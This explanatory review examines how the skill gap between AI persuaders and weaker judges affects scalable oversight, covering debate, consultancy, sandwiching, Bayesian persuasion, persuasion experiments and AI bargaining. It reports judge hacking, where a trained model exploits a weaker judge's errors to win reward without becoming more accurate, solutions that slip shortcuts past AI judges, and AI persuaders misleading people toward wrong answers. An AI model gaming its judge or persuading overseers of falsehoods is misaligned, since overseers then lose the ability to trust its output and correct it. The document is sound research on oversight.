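# How the skill gap between persuader and judge affects the oversight of stronger AI systems

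## Background: judging a party more able than oneself

Overseeing an AI system means checking, grading or correcting its output. People do much of this work, and other AI models now do a good deal of it too. It gets hard when the overseer is less able than the system, as when a reviewer must judge whether a long program or proof is right but could not have written it herself. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to work even then. Whether they do depends partly on the skill gap, which is the difference between the overseer's and the system's ability at the task, and partly on how the two interact.

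Mathematicians faced this problem on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model that reportedly made progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. The company withdrew three of them less than a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two used. A student can often see a wrong sign once somebody points to the line, but finding the line is hard, and nobody is expert in every field that the manuscripts cover.

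Developers also train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A program can score code and much of mathematics by running tests or comparing final answers. No such test exists for creative writing or the design of experiments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers rely on labels from human experts or ratings from other models for these tasks. A wrong grade then does more harm than a single mistake, because the model learns from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that if developers keep training with human feedback, that feedback has to stay accurate even after the models pass expert level.

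A weaker judge may still be able to oversee a stronger party, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm a factorisation that took a computer days to find. Mathematicians have taken this furthest with Lean, a programming language in which they can write a proof as code. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel could never have invented the proof, but its check works the same way however clever the author is. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a solution to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

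Language models show a similar asymmetry. Elasky and colleagues tested models that solved 60–74% of a set of coding and logic problems but correctly judged 76–91% of proposed answers. Some of that difference comes from the format, since a coin toss would get about half of the yes-or-no verdicts right but solve none of the problems.

Most work has no kernel to check it, though, and checking it can take nearly as much knowledge as producing it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI judges that looked for shortcuts in solutions to frontier science problems. A solution takes a shortcut when it reaches the right answer without the reasoning that the problem tests. The judges missed shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them to solve. Checking solutions step by step did not help much either. For example, a model can home in on a number by repeatedly halving an interval, which skips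 the analysis without introducing a false step. Only about 42% of the solutions that a step-by-step checker flagged contained a real shortcut.

### Persuaders, judges and two formats

A persuader is a party that argues for a conclusion, and a target is the party whose belief or decision the persuader tries to change. A judge is a target whose job is to decide which answer is correct. The judge can be a person or a model.

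Two formats recur in the AI experiments. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge, usually for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate. It is also closer to everyday use, because a user typically reviews one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

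How the consultant gets its answer greatly affects what the results mean. Kenton and colleagues, following earlier work, assign it the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, however much the consultants knew. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its answer, so the same judge would be right as often as the consultant. Kenton and colleagues concede that the assigned version is probably a weak baseline for debate.

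Some forms of debate also assign roles less strictly. In the version that Elasky and colleagues use, one model proposes an answer and a second, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Neither has to defend a position that contradicts its own assessment.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

The skill gap between persuader and judge makes oversight hard. In the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and the judges ranged from Gemini Pro 1.5 itself down to the much weaker Gemma 7B.

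The skill gap between two persuaders is separate from the gap between persuader and judge. It was zero in those same debates because one model played both sides. In a lawsuit where the richer party hires the better lawyer, by contrast, the judge may be as skilled as either lawyer, and the problem comes from the gap between the lawyers.

There can also be a skill gap between a model in training, called the policy, and the judge that rewards it. This differs from a single exchange between persuader and judge because the judge scores thousands of answers and training strengthens whatever scored well, including whatever happened to exploit the judge's mistakes. A policy can therefore benefit from those mistakes without being more able than the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, almost always against judges at least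 as large as themselves. The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. This is called judge hacking, where the trained model gains approval through the judge's errors without being right more often.

### How researchers make a gap, and how they measure it

The simplest way to create a gap between debaters and judge is to withhold information from the judge. The debaters read a long article, while the judge sees only the question and whatever passages they quote. This information gap is easy to control, but it is an unusual kind of weakness because giving the judge the article removes it. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge they tried, including weak ones, did best when it simply read the text. A person judging a system that reasons better than she does cannot close the gap by reading a document. Kenton and colleagues therefore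 added mathematics, logic and science questions on which both parties see the same material, so that any remaining difference is an ability gap.

Different measures of an ability gap give different results. Model size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is the crudest measure. In one of Wang's pairings, the judge had only 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy but solved nearly as many of the test problems, 58.5% against 61%. It also told the policy's right answers from its wrong ones at least as well as an older judge two and a half times its size.

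*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defends using benchmark scores to measure the skill gap because they reflect a broad range of abilities. But a model's overall ranking may not match its ability on the particular questions in an experiment. Carro and colleagues asked about scientific developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. AI judges that ranked below the debater on the leaderboards still answered about 80% of these questions correctly before any debate began, so the gap on the task was much smaller than the rankings might suggest. Human judges started at about 48%, in samples the researchers had balanced between people with right and wrong initial beliefs.

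Solo solve rate, the share of problems a model gets right on its own, at least measures ability on the task itself. Elasky and colleagues report it for five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the coding problems and its judge 65.2%, while gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge 59.0%. Although both gaps are close to nine points, debate raised the quality of the judge's verdicts over consultancy by 14 points in the Qwen pairing (7 with a simpler prompt) and made no detectable difference in the gpt-oss pairing. It also made no detectable difference in a third pairing, which had a wider gap of 13 points.

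Skill at spotting wrong answers distinguished these cases better. Where debate helped, the critic classified answers as right or wrong more accurately than the judge did alone, and where it failed, the two were about equally accurate. The pattern rests on only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. It makes sense, because a judge has little to gain from an adviser who is no better at the judge's task. But even this measure can mislead, because a stricter critic can look more skilled. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, three models of matched capability audited the same 300 solutions. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

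Skill at arguing also matters, and none of these numbers measures it separately. A debater arguing the wrong side of a question has to build a case against what it knows. Carro and colleagues give this as their reason for not reporting how many questions the debaters could answer on their own.

### The Elo rating

Wins and losses offer a way to measure skill in a contest directly. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, gives each player a number such that the difference between two numbers yields the expected chance of winning. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

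P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. With a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so the stronger side's chance is 1/1.316, or about 76%. A 400-point lead gives 1/1.1, or about 91%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point lead gives odds of 100 to 1. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and they apply only to the contest from which the ratings were calculated.

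That last condition is easy to forget, because researchers use the same scale for different contests. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) pitted overseers against adversaries and rated each model separately in the two roles. A lead in those ratings measures the gap between persuader and judge, or its equivalent in games without a judge. Kenton and colleagues instead rated debaters against each other before a fixed judge, which measures the gap between persuaders. They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing for correct and incorrect answers, and every debater rated higher when arguing for correct ones.

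A third rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two models. Engels and colleagues use it as a stand-in for general ability and fit curves relating it to success in each game. They call it imperfect because it may partly reflect what people like. A 200-point lead means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 76% of the time, which does not imply that this model would fool the other in 76% of attempts.

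### Sandwiching

Even when the gap can be measured, it is hard to tell whether oversight has worked, because if a system surpasses everyone, no one has the correct answers to check it against. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, known as sandwiching, in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a current model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts work with the model to produce an answer, and the experts check it. The method succeeds if the non-experts reach the experts' standard and have good reason to be confident that they did.

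The experts can take part only in the final check. If their labels are used in training, the experiment gives no evidence about a future in which there are no experts to ask. A 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised the idea and, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, tested a method much like open consultancy. Both teams replaced the experts with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weaker models, which makes experiments cheaper and quicker to run.

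A weaker model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains a model against a weaker AI judge, cautions that its judge and policy share similar architectures and training data. The gap between people and a superhuman system might produce different kinds of failure. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no current experiment fully reproduces the situation it is meant to represent.

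### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers use different standards for whether a judge is reliable. The weakest is that the judge does better than chance, so with two possible answers it should be right more than half the time. A more demanding standard is that the judge is right more often after hearing the persuaders than when it decides alone.

Results from Carro and colleagues show how much a judge's accuracy relative to chance can differ from its improvement over judging alone. Human judges picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, which was clearly better but still less than eight points above chance. Claude Sonnet 4, in the same role, went from 85.3% to 79.0%. It stayed far above chance, and the debate apparently made it less accurate, though the drop falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

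It is harder to establish whether verdicts are good enough to train on, because that depends on the kinds of errors the judge makes as well as its average accuracy. Elasky and colleagues explain that accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Systematic errors are also worse than random ones, because the policy will learn to exploit them, while random errors tend to average out.

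One of Wang's judges, a model with 3 billion parameters, seemed fairly accurate at first. Given a right and a wrong answer from the smaller policy, it scored the right one higher about 84% of the time. After 150 steps of training the policy against this judge, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%. Wrong answers that the judge accepted therefore made up at least 66% of all answers, up from at least 24%. Rewarding the same policy for truly correct answers didn't raise its accuracy over 150 steps either, so the judge's errors don't fully explain the lack of improvement. But that comparison doesn't account for the rise in accepted wrong answers. The 84% figure didn't predict this rise because Wang had measured it on answers from before the policy began to learn what the judge would accept.

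## One persuader and a weaker target

In the simplest arrangement, such as consultancy, one persuader and one target have a single exchange, with no opponent to point out bad arguments. How much the target can lose depends first on whether she takes the persuader's goals into account, and also partly on the persuader's skill.

### What a rational target can lose

Economists have worked out the case of a target who reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a defendant convicted whether or not he is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, but neither knows whether this one is. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result honestly. The judge sees how he chose to investigate and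 updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better than either with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some of the innocent ones too. Call the share of innocent defendants that it incriminates q. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

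P(guilty | incriminating result) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The judge convicts if this probability is at least one half, which holds when q is at most 3/7. (The model assumes she convicts when the two verdicts are equally good.) The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, so he picks q = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge convicts 60 people, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that half of the people she convicts are innocent.

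The judge's verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation therefore didn't improve her accuracy, although a full one would have made her right every time. It didn't reduce her accuracy either, and this holds well beyond this example. Someone who updates correctly can always ignore the evidence, so on average it can't make her decisions worse.

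The prosecutor does change the kind of error the judge makes. A judge who acquits everyone lets 30 guilty people go. After hearing the prosecutor, she makes just as many mistakes, but all of them are wrongful convictions. In oversight, these would be false positives, which do more harm than false negatives when a model learns from the verdicts.

A stricter judge does better because the prosecutor has to produce better evidence to persuade her. Suppose she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor then has to lower q to 1/21, and she is right in about 97% of cases.

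If a judge treats every incriminating result as proof of guilt and never asks how the prosecutor got it, the prosecutor can order an investigation that incriminates everybody. The judge then convicts all 100 defendants and is right 30% of the time. Smaller mistakes do less harm. A judge who convicts on every incriminating result is right in a share 1 − 0.7q of cases, where q is the chance that the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant. If she believes that q is 3/7 when it is really 6/7, she is right 40% of the time. The prosecutor tells no lies in any of these cases, so in this model the harm comes entirely from the judge's failure to discount for his motives.

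Discounting the prosecutor's evidence takes more than knowing that he wants a conviction, though, because the judge also needs a figure for q. In the model, she is given this figure, but a weaker judge would have to work out for herself how a more able persuader had selected his evidence. If she can't, she can still be right 70% of the time by ignoring him, but only if she realises that she can't work it out.

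### AI against skilled human persuaders

Most experiments on AI persuasion use contested political issues, which have no agreed correct answer, so a change of attitude does not count as an error. The experiments do show how much further a more skilled persuader can shift people's attitudes.

The hardest test of AI persuaders so far set them against people who had proved their skill at persuasion or practised it professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted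 with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all were instructed to argue by giving information.

All four groups of human persuaders did worse than the AI models:

| Human persuaders | Background | Shift in attitude beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
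| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still shifted people's views only about two thirds as much as the AI did.

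Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. In two four-hour sessions, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them, estimated separately for each experiment, was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

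Slowing the AI down narrowed its lead over the human debaters more than coaching the debaters did. The AI normally replied within a second, with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

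Even the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, who made four or five, yet it did no better. The debaters evidently got more out of each claim. But much of the gap in this experiment was a difference in speed. A judge can counter that by limiting how much a persuader writes and taking her time reading it, but she has no such simple remedy when the persuader reasons better than she does.

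However, the participants were bad at discounting. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In terms of the prosecutor example, the participants responded to the amount of incriminating evidence but had hardly any idea of q.

The AI was better than human persuaders at raising donations as well as at changing attitudes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

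Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This fading matters a good deal for politics but less for oversight, because a judge usually gives her verdict right after hearing the argument.

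An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no clear AI lead. On average, AI was ahead of human persuaders by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the average combines cases where AI did better than humans with cases where it did worse.

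Differences in models and format may explain why the two findings differ. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models in the studies they found ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of their twelve comparisons, people read a single fixed message, which removes any advantage in speed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that live conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues reviewed are too few to separate the effect of format from that of newer models. For recent models in live conversation, the 2026 experiments are better evidence.

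### Size, training and accuracy

The 2025 experiments suggest that persuasive skill doesn't simply grow with general ability, so a judge can't estimate it from a model's size or its place on a leaderboard. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with models ranging from half a billion parameters up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Among the models that AI companies had finished training in their own ways, persuasion had no reliable relationship with size.

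Training after the initial phase mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, roughly equal in size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least a dozen candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, as much as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

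In another experiment based on the prosecutor example, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models of various sizes try to shift the opinions of one fixed target, Llama 3.1 8B. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted them more. But when Cheng and You rewarded a model with only 3 billion parameters for successful persuasion, it became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its new skill carried over to targets it hadn't trained against. The right training can therefore make a small model much more skilled at persuasion than its target, even when the two are similar in general ability or the target is more capable.

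In the 2025 experiments, changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to instruct the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The figures for GPT-4.5 were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was also less accurate than the other version, by more than 12 percentage points.

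The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A judge still has to deal with them, and the 2026 participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

### Questions with a right answer

A 13-point shift on housing policy doesn't show whether the AI made anyone more wrong. Testing that requires questions with known answers and persuaders who sometimes argue for the wrong one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran such a quiz online. Each of 888 people answered ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with either another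 participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned this partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful. This setup has the same structure as consultancy with assigned answers.

| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
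|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the truth, and lowered it about twice as much as they did when arguing against the truth.

Persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so the two columns can be averaged. The average is 70.2% with a human persuader, the same as working alone, and 68.8% with Claude, a difference small enough to be chance. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, these people were on balance no better off for having listened. In a follow-up study with a different model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions, quiz takers were worse off for having listened. Their accuracy was 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one, averaging 70.7%,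 whereas people working alone got 75.3%. A perfectly rational target would not score lower than she would alone, so these quiz takers must have trusted the model too much.

The quiz takers learned a little as they went along. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in how often people gave the answer it argued for, and this lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly because of questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers evidently noticed that Claude was misleading them, since they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. They followed its advice 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Noticing that a human persuader was misleading them made no such difference.

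This resembles the discounting that the prosecutor model calls for, with the target estimating q from experience. She can only do this if she catches some of the wrong arguments. An ordinary person can do that with trivia questions, but someone reviewing proofs she can't follow may never catch a wrong one, and then she can't estimate q from experience.

Liu and colleagues found that Claude's persuasiveness was linked to words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". But in the 2026 experiments on political issues, the AI models used fewer such words than their human rivals and still beat them. Different things may persuade people on matters of opinion and matters of fact.

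### Is a more able target harder to persuade?

A less able target might seem bound to be easier to persuade, but psychologists have long had a reason to doubt it. In 1968 William McGuire split persuasion into two steps. The target has to take in the message, which means paying attention to it and understanding it, and then she has to yield to it:

P(change of mind) = P(taking in the message) × P(yielding to it)

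A more able person is more likely to understand an argument but less likely to yield to it, because she also finds more of its faults. Suppose ability a runs from 0 to 1, a person's chance of understanding the message is a, and her chance of yielding once she understands it is 1 − a. The chance of persuasion is then a(1 − a), which is 0.09 at ability 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 at 0.9, so people in the middle are the easiest to persuade. If the message is so simple that everybody understands it, only the chance of yielding matters, and the least able are the easiest to persuade.

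In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood reviewed the experiments relevant to this idea. They did find that people with moderate self-esteem were the easiest to persuade, a result cited in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), a study of AI targets. But they found no such peak in the middle for intelligence. Less intelligent people changed their minds more readily, possibly because the messages in such experiments are usually easy to follow. The political conversations of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

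In oversight, the messages may be hard to follow. McGuire's account suggests that a judge who understands none of a long technical argument is hard to persuade. This gives her only limited protection, because she still has to give a verdict, and if she ignores the argument she can only guess.

#### AI models as targets

Researchers can vary the target's ability more widely with AI models than with any sample of people. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another. On factual questions, they counted only cases where the target started with the right answer and the persuader argued for a wrong one. Targets weaker at mathematics gave in more often, while the persuader's ability made much less difference.

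Some of these models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Turning this on made a target less likely to give up a right answer, by about 3 points when it saw only the persuader's argument and by about 10 points when it also saw the persuader's reasoning. But targets were also swayed by length alone. In one comparison, adding the persuader's reasoning to its message raised the success rate from 46% to 66%. Filling the same space with random fragments of text raised it to 62%, and filling it with repetitions of the conclusion raised it to 71%. The human participants had a milder form of the same weakness, as they were swayed more by the number of claims than by their accuracy.

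Other tests gave partly similar results. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four models argue for false claims, such as that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. GPT-4o resisted persuasion far better than the three smaller models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but two of those models were better persuaders.

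A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it resists persuasion. Huang and colleagues sent six models up to four rounds of messages arguing for wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, gave in almost immediately and kept its answer on only 3.5% of questions. But Qwen 2.5 7B kept its answer on 49%, while the larger Qwen 2.5 72B did so on only 33%.

About four fifths of that reversal comes from a single set of questions, which asked whether a statement was hate speech. On those questions, the small Qwen resisted persuasion 61% of the time and the large one 20%. The large model resisted slightly more often than the small one on general knowledge (61% to 58%), but less often on medical questions (17% to 29%). Judgements about hate speech depend on values as much as on facts, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training explains why some models defend them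 so firmly. Zhao and colleagues found models easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. Resistance to persuasion on contested issues is therefore poor evidence of how well a judge will keep to a right answer.

One test even shows McGuire's peak in the middle. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compares four sizes of an older Qwen model as targets. The 7-billion-parameter version changed its beliefs more than the two smaller ones did, while the 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed its beliefs. The proposed explanation, which is close to McGuire's, is that a mid-sized model can follow a complex argument but lacks the firm knowledge to resist it. Making the persuader larger had little effect here too.

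In these results, the target's ability usually mattered more than the persuader's on factual questions, so pairings with the same skill gap may have quite different outcomes. A single skill gap doesn't capture this difference, because it widens by the same amount whether the persuader gets stronger or the target gets weaker. All of these targets date from 2025 or earlier, and the persuaders were rarely far ahead of them, so the persuader's ability might matter more when the persuader is much stronger.

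#### Resistance is only half of good judgement

In the factual tests with AI targets, the persuaders argued only for wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Huang and colleagues found that after training on attempts to mislead it, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time, although the Llama models barely improved. The 98.6% score doesn't show whether the model would still accept a valid correction.

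A judge needs to be able to accept right arguments and reject wrong ones. Suttle and Lillis (2026) discuss the tension between these abilities in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, in connection with AI models that decide legal questions. They point out that a judge who never responds to a good argument is a bad judge, and so is one who always sides with the most convincing advocate. A judge's quality depends on how much more often she accepts right arguments than wrong ones.

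In the quiz, people chose the right answer 85% of the time when a human persuader argued for it, and the wrong answer 35% of the time when he argued for that, a difference of 50 points. With Claude, the figures were 89% and 46%, a difference of 43 points. Claude persuaded people more often than the human did in both cases, but the increase was about three times as large when arguing for the wrong answer (11 points, compared with 4 for the right answer).

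## Bargaining between parties of unequal skill

A person being persuaded often can't tell how much she stands to lose by listening. Bargaining usually makes this easier to judge, because each party has her own price limit and can refuse any offer that breaches it. For decades, researchers have studied how much skill matters in bargaining, first among people and more recently among AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf.

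### How far skill can move a price

Suppose a seller needs at least 60 for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to 100. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, so they have a surplus of 40 to divide. At a price of 80, each gains 20. This even split follows from a theory of John Nash's, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for AI bargainers.

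If the buyer is a much better negotiator, he may get the price down to 61. The seller then gains 1 instead of 20, but she is better off than if she kept the bicycle. An outside option, meaning the best she can get elsewhere, protects her further. If someone else has offered her 75, she has no reason to accept less, and the price has to fall between 75 and 100.

This protection works only if the seller knows her limit and keeps to it. A seller who needs at least 60 but thinks 50 is enough may sell at 52 and end up 8 worse off than if she had made no deal.

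Skill is also not the only thing that moves the price within the range. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, it plays no part at all. Two perfectly rational parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to a party to a fraction δ of what it was. The proposer has to leave the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and making its own offer in the next round. The proposer's share of the surplus is then

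share = (1 − δ_other) / (1 − δ_proposer × δ_other)

If δ is 0.9 for both and the buyer proposes first, he gets 53% of the 40, at a price of about 79. If the seller urgently needs the money and her δ is 0.4 while his stays at 0.9, he gets 94%, at a price of 62.50. Someone who saw only that price might attribute it to his negotiating skill. A lopsided deal is therefore poor evidence of a skill gap unless both sides had equal patience and equally good alternatives.

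### What makes a person a better negotiator

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) pooled the available studies of negotiation in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted outcomes. The effects were stronger in field data than in the laboratory. They concluded that the field's long-standing consensus, that individual differences hardly affect who does well, was wrong.

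More intelligent negotiators don't necessarily win a larger share of a deal's value. Many negotiations cover several terms, such as price and delivery date, and the parties can increase the total value if each gives way on the terms that matter more to the other. *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a study by Hillary Elfenbein and others in which highly intelligent negotiators created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it for themselves. Overall, they did not perform significantly better.

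Some negotiating skills help the other side. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of a negotiation between an employee and a recruiter, found that negotiators who were good at recognising emotions produced larger joint gains and larger gains for the person they were bargaining with. It found no link between general mental ability and the outcome.

Experiments may also miss some differences in skill because they leave little room for preparation. Sharma and colleagues found that conscientiousness was the only one of the five main personality traits that predicted none of the outcomes. But *From Preparation to Performance* (2025) reports experiments with looser constraints than usual, in which conscientious people planned more and got better results for themselves.

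Even a perfect measure of each person's skill would leave much of the variation in negotiation outcomes unexplained. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues used twins to separate the effect of the individuals from the effect of the pairing. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic outcomes than the individuals did. A single Elo rating can't show that a negotiator beats most people but does badly against one type of opponent.

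### Stronger agents against weaker ones

AI agents make it easier to study a skill gap, because researchers can swap one model for another and leave everything else unchanged. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and houses. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw an estimate of the wholesale cost, and only the buyer saw its own budget. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

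The choice of seller mattered much more than the choice of buyer. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was selling, the best and worst buyers got average discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was buying, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weaker agent costs its user. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on an average discount of 6.1%. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, the discount fell to 3.0% and the buyer paid about 2% more. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the discount rose to 17.4% and the seller took in 14% less. The seller's profit fell by a larger percentage, since its costs stayed the same.

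Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods instead of simulated sales. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them over Slack for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods based on the results of one all-Opus market, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

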